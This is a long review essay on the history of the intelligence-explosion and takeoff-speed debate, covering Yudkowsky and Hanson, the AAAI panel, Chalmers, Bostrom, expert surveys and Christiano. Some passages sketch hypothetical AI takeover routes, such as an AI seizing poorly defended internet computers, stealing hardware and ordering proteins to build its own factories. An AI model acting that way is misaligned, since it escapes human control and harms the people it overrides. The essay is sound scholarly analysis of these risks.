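An AI might cross the threshold in several ways. In a cascade, one advance happens to lead to a different one, as farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. An insight, such as calculus, makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. An AI that was improving itself too slowly to matter might also seize the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if its methods were so wasteful that 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as effective, that gain could push it past the threshold. Yudkowsky added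 "magic", meaning methods that a smarter mind would find but people cannot foresee, much as the Victorians did not foresee nanotechnology.

He concluded from this that a self-improving AI would either stall or "go FOOM". A smooth takeoff at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

This is the weakest inference in his case. His equation, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, describes smooth exponential growth for any positive *m*, whether *y* doubles every hour or every thirty years. One reader made this objection in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, and another asked how someone who declined to make quantitative predictions could rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that people can estimate how small a target is without predicting the path towards it, as they can for an asteroid that might hit the Earth.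 But to call the target small, he needed a reason to think that most values of *m* produce growth much faster or slower than human timescales. He offered mainly the general point that human conditions are a small part of what is possible.

Fermi's pile also shows why crossing the critical threshold does little to determine how fast a reaction grows. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and that the pile would not have sustained itself without them. Because of this delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster. The difference came from the wait between generations, which Ord calls the generation time. If each of an AI's improvements requires a three-month training run, that wait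 would slow its growth in the same way.

Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. One reader of the 2008 posts compared Hanson to Fermi because he drew a definite prediction from established theory, while Yudkowsky warned only in general terms that surprises happen. Another thought the comparison too generous to Hanson, whose model was a rough line through a handful of historical events.

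### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky did have one piece of evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. Natural selection had already done it, and his argument from that record runs as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. They share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have broadly similar anatomy.
2. Natural selection worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force throughout.
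3. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, progress should have slowed to a crawl. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.
4. Returns therefore held up well, at least as far as human level.
5. A competent designer should do better than natural selection, which took about five million years to make the brain five times larger. A successful AI might move onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

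Yudkowsky cautioned that the gap between chimpanzees and people only lightly suggests that some threshold exists, since a few million years is enough time for many separate adaptations. He also called the comparison between early human species "incredibly oversimplified".

Hanson instead attributes the human lead to language, which let people pass on what they learned and accumulate useful content over generations. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the design of the brain came first. Other animals had been accumulating content for millions of years longer, but people still outcompeted them because only people had the kind of brain that can develop such content. Hanson argued that if a group of people with better-designed brains lived alone in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them by drawing on the much larger base of content that society has built up.

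Both of them may be right about people, but if so, the fourth step is weaker. If a modest change in the brain let our ancestors start storing knowledge across generations, then much of the enormous gain that followed came from the stored knowledge. A species can make that change only once, and an AI that learned to read would quickly acquire the same knowledge. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI would gain from its next improvement.

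### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson preferred to start from economic history, which he sees as long stretches of steady growth with rare jumps to a much faster rate. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
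| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In the debate, Hanson forecast an even shorter doubling time of a week to a month. He thought the change would take a few years at most once it began, and would be substantially overdue if it had not happened within a century.

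Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating a trend past the point where its cause changes. How fast chips have improved depends partly on how fast human engineers think. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect progress to speed up. He also could not believe that the next big invention would produce the same doubling time whether it was a superintelligent AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points.

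Häggström, a statistician, was not convinced by Hanson's series either, because two speed-ups are too few to establish a law and there is little theory to explain why the pattern should continue. Hanson himself put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, so his claim was that a weak pattern is a better guide than an untested theory. That is reasonable as a starting point, but it doesn't help predict how far ahead any one project might get.

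### One winner or a whole economy

Hanson turned to competition between firms and listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. A few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaked information, shared standards and dependence on suppliers narrow it. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but the first farmers and industrialists gained far less from their lead. Hanson attributed this mainly to information becoming much harder to contain.

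Yudkowsky accepted the list but disputed how it applied to AI. The systems he saw at conferences had so little in common that he doubted any two of them could share much of what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design, if each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own idea of it, would in effect be thinking in different languages. An improvement would therefore stay inside the system that made it, and so would the further improvements that built on it. Hanson answered that young technologies always come in a confusing variety and later settle on a few standard designs, which makes sharing easier.

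Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how many new ideas a takeoff would require. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten big insights stood between existing AI and a machine that could take off, or perhaps only one or two important ones. A small team could plausibly find that many. Hanson thought that powerful insights into how to design a mind were rare, and that AI would improve as most technologies do, through many small contributions.

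Hanson also expected people to copy human brains before they could design artificial minds. A brain emulation is software that runs a detailed scan of a particular person's brain, so nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks to make one. In 2008 he guessed that the technology was two to six decades away, and veteran AI researchers had told him that hand-coded intelligence would probably take longer. Companies could copy emulated workers at will, so the workforce and the economy would grow explosively even if no single worker was smarter than a person.

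The 2011 debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson argued that they would not. He reported a "win" in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, but added that contrarians usually win such debates. He concluded that one team was quite unlikely to find a design powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

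The economist Bryan Caplan thought even Hanson conceded too much. He wrote for Econlib (2013) that very intelligent people who spend their careers studying intelligence do not seem to get smarter, and that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. Readers replied that these people cannot rewrite their own brains the way programmers routinely rewrite software, and that a process can level off far above the human range.

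### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was Yudkowsky's attempt to restate the dispute in terms an economist could work with. Suppose an AI spends its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and so becomes able to do more thinking. How much more does it get for each unit it puts in? Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He sketches three possible worlds, using Fermi's *k* as a loose label:

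- *k* below 1, the "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement. If 1,000 units of work yield only ln(1,000), or about 6.91 units of improvement, reinvesting that improvement raises the yield to 6.915, and there the process more or less stops. Millions of artificial geniuses would accomplish little more than one.
- *k* slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion". AI gradually takes over a larger share of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up everywhere at once. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
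- *k* far above 1 with short delays, the "intelligence explosion". One AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware, with no need to wait for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it can design proteins, order them by email from laboratories that deliver within days, and use them to build its own molecular factories.

Yudkowsky's evidence about brain size is subtler than in 2008. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so he infers that the benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving and made better use of each addition. This is evidence against the fizzle, but it doesn't show how much smarter a brain gets when it doubles in size. The benefit could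 also have risen without better software. Yudkowsky himself had guessed in 2008 that language gave rise to politics, and that politics rewarded outwitting other people. In that kind of arms race, a bigger brain is an advantage even if it is hardly better at engineering.

On speed, he noted that neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. A mind that could use such chips well might do years of thinking in a day, though its experiments would run no faster. He was much less optimistic about adding more minds, because four chimpanzees do not add up to one human and he thought that science had gained more from extra decades than from extra scientists. He therefore ranked having more minds below having bigger or faster ones, and ranked better-designed minds highest. If extra minds add so little, a takeoff in which a company runs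 huge numbers of AI researchers at once should be slower than the size of the workforce suggests.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this evidence leaves much undecided. Nobody understood the range of possible thinking machines as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody could calculate the point at which improvement would sustain itself, and he did not expect anyone to work out when an explosion would happen. He hoped only to learn whether improvement could sustain itself at all, and whether growth would then be gentle or violent. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical facts would refute it, and he invited economists to help. In his own paper, he mostly does not do this. He argues informally for one range of curves, and a reader who gives less weight to human evolution can accept every fact he cites and still expect gentle growth.

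### The two pictures and AI as companies built it

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) searched the debate for predictions that the following fifteen years had tested, and rated Hanson slightly ahead. It described the search for clear predictions in 700 pages as painful, and several of its verdicts drew objections.

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He estimated in 2008 that a well-designed mind about as clever as a person could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI advances when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The following year AlexNet, an image-recognition network that was much larger than usual and trained on graphics chips, began the boom in neural networks. The computing power used in leading training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020, rising roughly 65,000-fold.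 Yudkowsky later argued that better researchers would not have needed so much. That could be true, and better algorithms have contributed a great deal. Some readers of the retrospective suspect that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress with today's methods. But nobody who relied on his 2008 account would have expected AI development to become a business for companies that can afford enormous data centres.

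Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about general models. Hanson admired Cyc and dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models were built in a very similar way, and one model can write code, translate and answer questions about medicine. Yudkowsky has said that models such as GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued. The retrospective could not find a clear prediction in the debate that such systems would be simple, though Yudkowsky did predict that they would be general.

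Hanson was right that accumulated human knowledge matters. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that such knowledge is worth little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without it. The general systems that followed learned from a large fraction of everything people have written. But Hanson wrongly supposed that people would have to enter the knowledge by hand.

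Brain emulation has not arrived. Hanson's forecast of two to six decades from 2008 gives a range of 2028 to 2068, so it could still prove right, but his guess that emulations would come before capable AI looks wrong.

The verdict on sharing is the most disputed. AI designs converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, just as Hanson said young technologies do. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text, and it spreads from one company to another. Christiano nevertheless sided with Yudkowsky on this point in a comment on the retrospective, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse surprisingly little of the old ones. Still, what one model has learned does pass to others, though mostly through its outputs. Other readers pointed to hobbyists who were already improving small models by training them on text from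 GPT-4.

Several companies have stayed within months of one another in capability, and no small, unknown team has come to dominate the field. So far the industry looks much more like the economy Hanson described than like the "brain in a box in a basement" of the 2011 debate. But people did most of the research behind this progress, and Yudkowsky expected the pattern to break only when an AI could do that research itself.

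## 2009 to 2017: how AI researchers and institutions received the warning

In 2008, while Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing on their blog, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, took up the same question. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in AI research. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom were not on the panel.

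After months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, because their field was moving so fast. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) contrasted this with AI, whose researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

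The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that examined these ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely they were and returning attention to nearer problems. Even so, some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different forms were. The panel also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes.

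Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to explain why they felt comfortable, but the interim report does not include an explanation. The panel was more cautious about crime. It knew of no malware that used machine learning to study its victims, but recommended working on defences before any appeared.

About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. By then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. The neural networks responsible used ideas from the mid-1980s with vastly more data and computing power. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. The panel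 had been reassured partly by the slow pace of AI, but AlexNet succeeded only three years after the Asilomar meeting.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, thought academics had neglected an important argument, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step failed. He distinguished three levels of ability. "AI" at least matches an average person, "AI+" beats the cleverest person alive, and "AI++" is as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

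1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

Each premise holds only if no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have to build intelligent systems. Examples include wars, resource shortages, and a decision not to go ahead. If any obstacle counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

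For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. He supported the second by noting that engineers can usually improve software soon after they write it. Brain emulation is an exception, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Emulation might still help people find a method they could improve.

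The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Roughly, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can build will be at least 10% more intelligent than the best system the other can build. If that holds for 49 generations, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold. If the gains keep halving instead, intelligence soon levels off, as in the earlier example of Good's argument.

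Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument but offered little evidence for it. He pointed out that Turing's advantage over an ordinary person had allowed him to design a computer, while an ordinary person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater general intelligence does not necessarily bring greater skill at design.

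Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation, including a deliberate decision to stop. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block AI research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half.

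### Twenty-six replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his count, four wholeheartedly endorsed the idea of a singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in any detail.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the gains from one system to the next might shrink. Chalmers answered that his definitions ruled this out, because they required each new system to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. But defining a system this way doesn't mean anyone will be able to build it, so McDermott's objection remains. Chalmers's better answer was that even if intelligence stopped rising just above the human level, machines could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined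 a being that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI could never produce AI++, because an ordinary computer cannot create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the same computational class, which leaves room in that class for something far cleverer than a person. The objection would work only if people were already near the top of the class.

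Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because people might become vastly more intelligent anyway. He noted that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and that human culture was also developing. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley replied by applying Good's argument to education. Suppose people train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, including training teachers. The superteacher could then train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this, because the capacity of pupils' brains limits what even a perfect teacher can achieve. The parody has the same logical form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish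 that an intelligence explosion would happen. That depends on whether AI design has a similar limit, and how far away it is. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the same problem as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

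Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement requires. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system improves, it supplies more, and eventually it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it supplies most of the effort itself.

Ordinary products are far from crossover, for the reason Häggström gave about word processors. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, estimated in *Superintelligence 6* that making Google's search engine 10% faster to use would save the company's own staff only about 0.05% of their working time.

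To see what changes at crossover, suppose an AI starts with an ability of 10 and people's work adds 10 points a year. The AI's own work adds a tenth of its current ability each year, which is 1 point at the start. Crossover comes at an ability of 100, when the two contributions are equal. The second row of the table shows this case, and the first shows what people would achieve alone. In the last two rows, recalcitrance also changes as the AI improves.

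| Who does the work, and how recalcitrance changes | Time from 10 to 100 | Time from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, constant | 9 years | 90 years |
| People and AI, constant | 6 years | 17 years |
| People and AI, rises in proportion to ability | 30 years | 730 years |
| People and AI, falls in proportion to ability | 1.7 years | 7 months |

The AI's help cuts the time before crossover from nine years to six, and the time after it from 90 years to 17. But recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, matters far more than crossover does. If each improvement makes the next one harder in proportion, progress settles at about one point a year, even though the AI does nearly all the work. If each improvement makes the next one easier, ability in theory reaches infinity in under two and a half years.

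Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would probably fall or stay low around human level, and concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than a slower one. To illustrate a fast takeoff, he supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while people put in a constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so recalcitrance must have halved each time. He then supposed that the AI begins contributing at crossover, when its effort equals people's. In this model, its capacity doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18, the time that people alone would have needed for one doubling.

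Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The 18-month figure comes largely from computer chips, and the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The recalcitrance of chips was therefore rising, by Bostrom's own formula. His theory correctly identifies recalcitrance as the quantity that matters most, but its main weakness is that it assumes a value for it, and the historical record he relies on is evidence against that value.

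Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. On the chess rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can look like slow growth on another. We can also infer little about software from the evidence on chips, because an AI could improve software without building a factory.

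Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made a more theoretical objection. An AI that wants to predict the world better can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or collect more data. Accuracy cannot exceed perfection, and the hardware limits speed. Benthall also argued that a system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data, and that collecting data depends on the outside world. He concluded that a system could not get far by rewriting its own software. But his argument only shows that these limits exist, not how close today's systems are to them. Benthall also wrote, incorrectly, that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance, meaning that intelligence becomes harder to improve. Bostrom expects diminishing returns from several routes to greater intelligence, including drugs, and eventually from brain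 emulation.

Bostrom also expected low recalcitrance because an AI project could quickly buy more hardware, and because a machine able to read could rapidly absorb everything on the internet. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Developers later trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still well below human level at most tasks, which mostly used up this source of sudden improvement.

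### An open letter and a principle

By 2015, concern about advanced AI had become respectable. In January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that called for more research on making AI safe and useful. Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz, Selman, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind. Musk gave $10 million for research grants the same month.

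The letter owed part of its wide appeal to its mild wording. It asked for AI systems that do what people want, and it did not mention an intelligence explosion. The longer research agenda attached to it discussed the idea, repeating the AAAI panel's scepticism and its advice to study the subject anyway. A researcher could therefore sign the letter without believing that a fast takeoff was likely.

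Two years later, the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. The twenty-second requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both signed the principles.

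In 2009, leading researchers wanted to reassure the public about self-improvement. By 2017, many of them had agreed to control it. But the principle committed nobody to anything specific, because it did not define "rapidly", describe the control measures or name anyone to enforce them. Companies did not begin to publish their own detailed rules until 2023.

### The dismissals

Two members of the AAAI panel became well-known critics of the new concern. One of them, Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison assumes that work on a distant problem can wait until the problem is close. That is reasonable if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff most of the time to prepare comes before the problem is visible.

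Etzioni tried to show that most experts agreed with the critics. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he reported asking 193 fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". Three-quarters therefore expected it eventually. Etzioni concluded from these answers that experts saw no threat, although he had not asked them about danger. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that someone can expect superintelligence in 30 years and still worry about it.

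François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the widely used programming library Keras, rejected the mechanism itself in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He had three main arguments:

- Intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. A human brain suits a human body and a human upbringing, so nobody can raise "intelligence" in general as if turning up a dial.
- A person's surroundings limit what they can achieve. Most people with extremely high IQs do not make great discoveries, and most human ability lies in language, books, tools and institutions, outside any one brain.
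- Self-improving systems already exist, and they do not explode. Science produces better tools for doing science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in Chollet's view progress has been roughly linear.

In *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) summarise Chollet as arguing that basic constraints or diminishing returns would prevent AI from rapidly passing beyond human understanding and control.

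Yudkowsky wrote a long reply within weeks. He answered the first argument by saying that no mind can do well in every conceivable universe, but the actual universe has a lot of order that a general learner can exploit. Humans have designed rockets with brains that evolved on the savannah. The second argument has weakened since 2017, because language models have learned much of the knowledge that Chollet said lay outside the individual brain.

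Chollet's strongest argument, about science, is a version of rising recalcitrance. If exponentially more scientists produce only steady progress, each discovery must be getting harder. But so far the number of scientists has depended on births, schools and budgets, and discoveries have done little to increase it. In an intelligence explosion, each advance in AI would enlarge or improve the research workforce. Chollet's history of science shows that problems get harder, but not whether they would get harder faster than an automated workforce could grow.

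### What researchers answered in surveys

Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how likely a version of the argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Grace's team first reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and later surveys repeated the question.

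| Survey year | People who took the survey | Likely or quite likely | About even | Unlikely or quite unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 29% | 24% | 47% |

Only some of the people in each survey received this question, and between 15% and 21% of those invited took part, so differences of a few points mean little. The latest answers date from the autumn of 2023 and may not reflect current opinion. They still show that the AAAI panel's scepticism was not the settled view of the field seven years later, in 2016, when half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being correct.

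Opinion on the explosion argument hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is surprising because ChatGPT came out between them, and the typical forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers seem to have treated the new systems as evidence about when powerful AI would arrive, not about what would happen afterwards. That was reasonable, since a chatbot built by people was little evidence of how well AI could build its successor.

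In an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked experts how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answer among 170 respondents was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers in the sample, the medians were 5% and 50%. Most experts therefore expected a transition long enough for people to respond, but few ruled out a fast takeoff. In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

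### "No fire alarm"

In October 2017, Yudkowsky offered an explanation for why so few people had acted. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. People look at one another to judge whether something is an emergency, and they all see others trying to look calm.

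Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this problem by making it socially acceptable to get up and leave, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. He claimed that nothing would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability). No single achievement would make everyone agree that it was time to act, and experts would keep saying the technology was decades away until very late. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

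He had also asked a panel of experts at a conference to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Selman had used one to illustrate what AI still lacked: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." The reader has to work out that "it" refers to the table, not the ball. Language models could answer about 90% of such questions correctly by 2019.

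That example supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts are poor at saying what AI cannot soon do. His larger claim is harder to test, because researchers who stay calm after an impressive result may be copying one another or may have looked at the evidence and decided that the danger is still distant. The flat survey answers from 2016 to 2023 fit both explanations. Also, anyone in the smoke experiment could have reported a fire, whereas researchers in 2017 disagreed about whether there were any signs of danger.

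### From a speculation to a workshop topic

In April 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences, hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro called "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement". Its subject was "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems" (ICLR, 2026). The organisers wrote that AI agents were now rewriting their own code and instructions, and that the field lacked reliable ways to measure and control these changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the organisers, had been among the four wholehearted supporters in Chalmers's symposium.

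The AAAI panel had asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The ICLR workshop was mostly about more modest kinds of improvement. Its *Accepted Papers* (2026) list includes work on training language models through games against themselves, on better memory for AI agents, and on agents that learn to make more attractive academic presentations. Each of these systems improves at particular tasks, but this kind of improvement can stop after a few rounds and need not make the system better at designing AI. Other papers, such as one on automating AI research, came closer to Good's idea.

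The organisers also treated safety mainly as an engineering matter. Their call for papers listed it as one of six headings, with examples such as long-run stability and the risk that an update makes a system worse. ICLR listed Tencent and Meta as the workshop's sponsors. The organisers accepted 110 papers, and their rules barred papers written by AI.

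## 2018 to 2021: the case for a gradual takeoff within the safety community

By 2018 some of the people most worried about advanced AI no longer expected a sudden takeoff. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made their case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), arguing that AI would transform the world for years before anyone built a system powerful enough to take it over. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the years before superintelligent AI existed, not about how powerful it would be.

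In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and he and Christiano then argued directly for about two hours. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the fullest record of the dispute.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will usually build it first.
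2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owners almost as much military power.
3. People will see powerful AI coming and invest heavily in it, so they will not leave the slightly worse version unbuilt.
4. Very large effects will therefore come before the most extreme ones.

He supported the third step with an argument about investment. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The more powerful system can only come as a surprise if every investor missed that opportunity.

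Christiano's takeoff is gradual only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano expected it to double in eight years before it ever doubled in two, and in four years before it ever doubled in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, well above China's rate in its fastest decades. He expected growth to keep accelerating after that, so the gradual path also ends in explosive growth. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

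Yudkowsky thought the second step was invalid because an AI might contain 95% of the ideas in a later system and have almost none of its effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions a year before Bitcoin. Most of the essay is about whether AI will be a similar exception.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Human evolution was the most difficult case for Christiano's view. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Alexander applied the same pattern to AI. Animals have been evolving complex brains for roughly 500 million years, and our ancestors went from something like a chimpanzee to modern humans in the last seven million. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so in the same proportion its final stretch would take about one year. A chimpanzee-level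 AI could hardly double world output, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano replied that evolution was not optimizing for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing tools or accumulating knowledge, so natural selection left easy improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems from the start and would take such improvements as soon as they found them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the boss had ignored profit for years.

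Yudkowsky accepted that this difference should change the shape of the curve. But he argued that human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and the same brains later designed nuclear power plants, so some small changes to a mind must bring a great deal of generality at once. AI developers could come across such a change too. The human example is good evidence that such changes are possible, but weaker evidence that developers who test each system on many tasks would miss all the useful designs in between. Alexander was persuaded that the comparison with human evolution deserved little weight. He also noticed that Yudkowsky kept returning to it, despite having argued that people should reason about how AI works instead of arguing by analogy.

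### Missing ingredients and thresholds

A fast takeoff could also come from the discovery of a single missing idea. Christiano replied that such ideas had rarely mattered so much in the history of technology, and that AI had depended on them even less. He asked for examples, and Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the transformer, and two systems from DeepMind: AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

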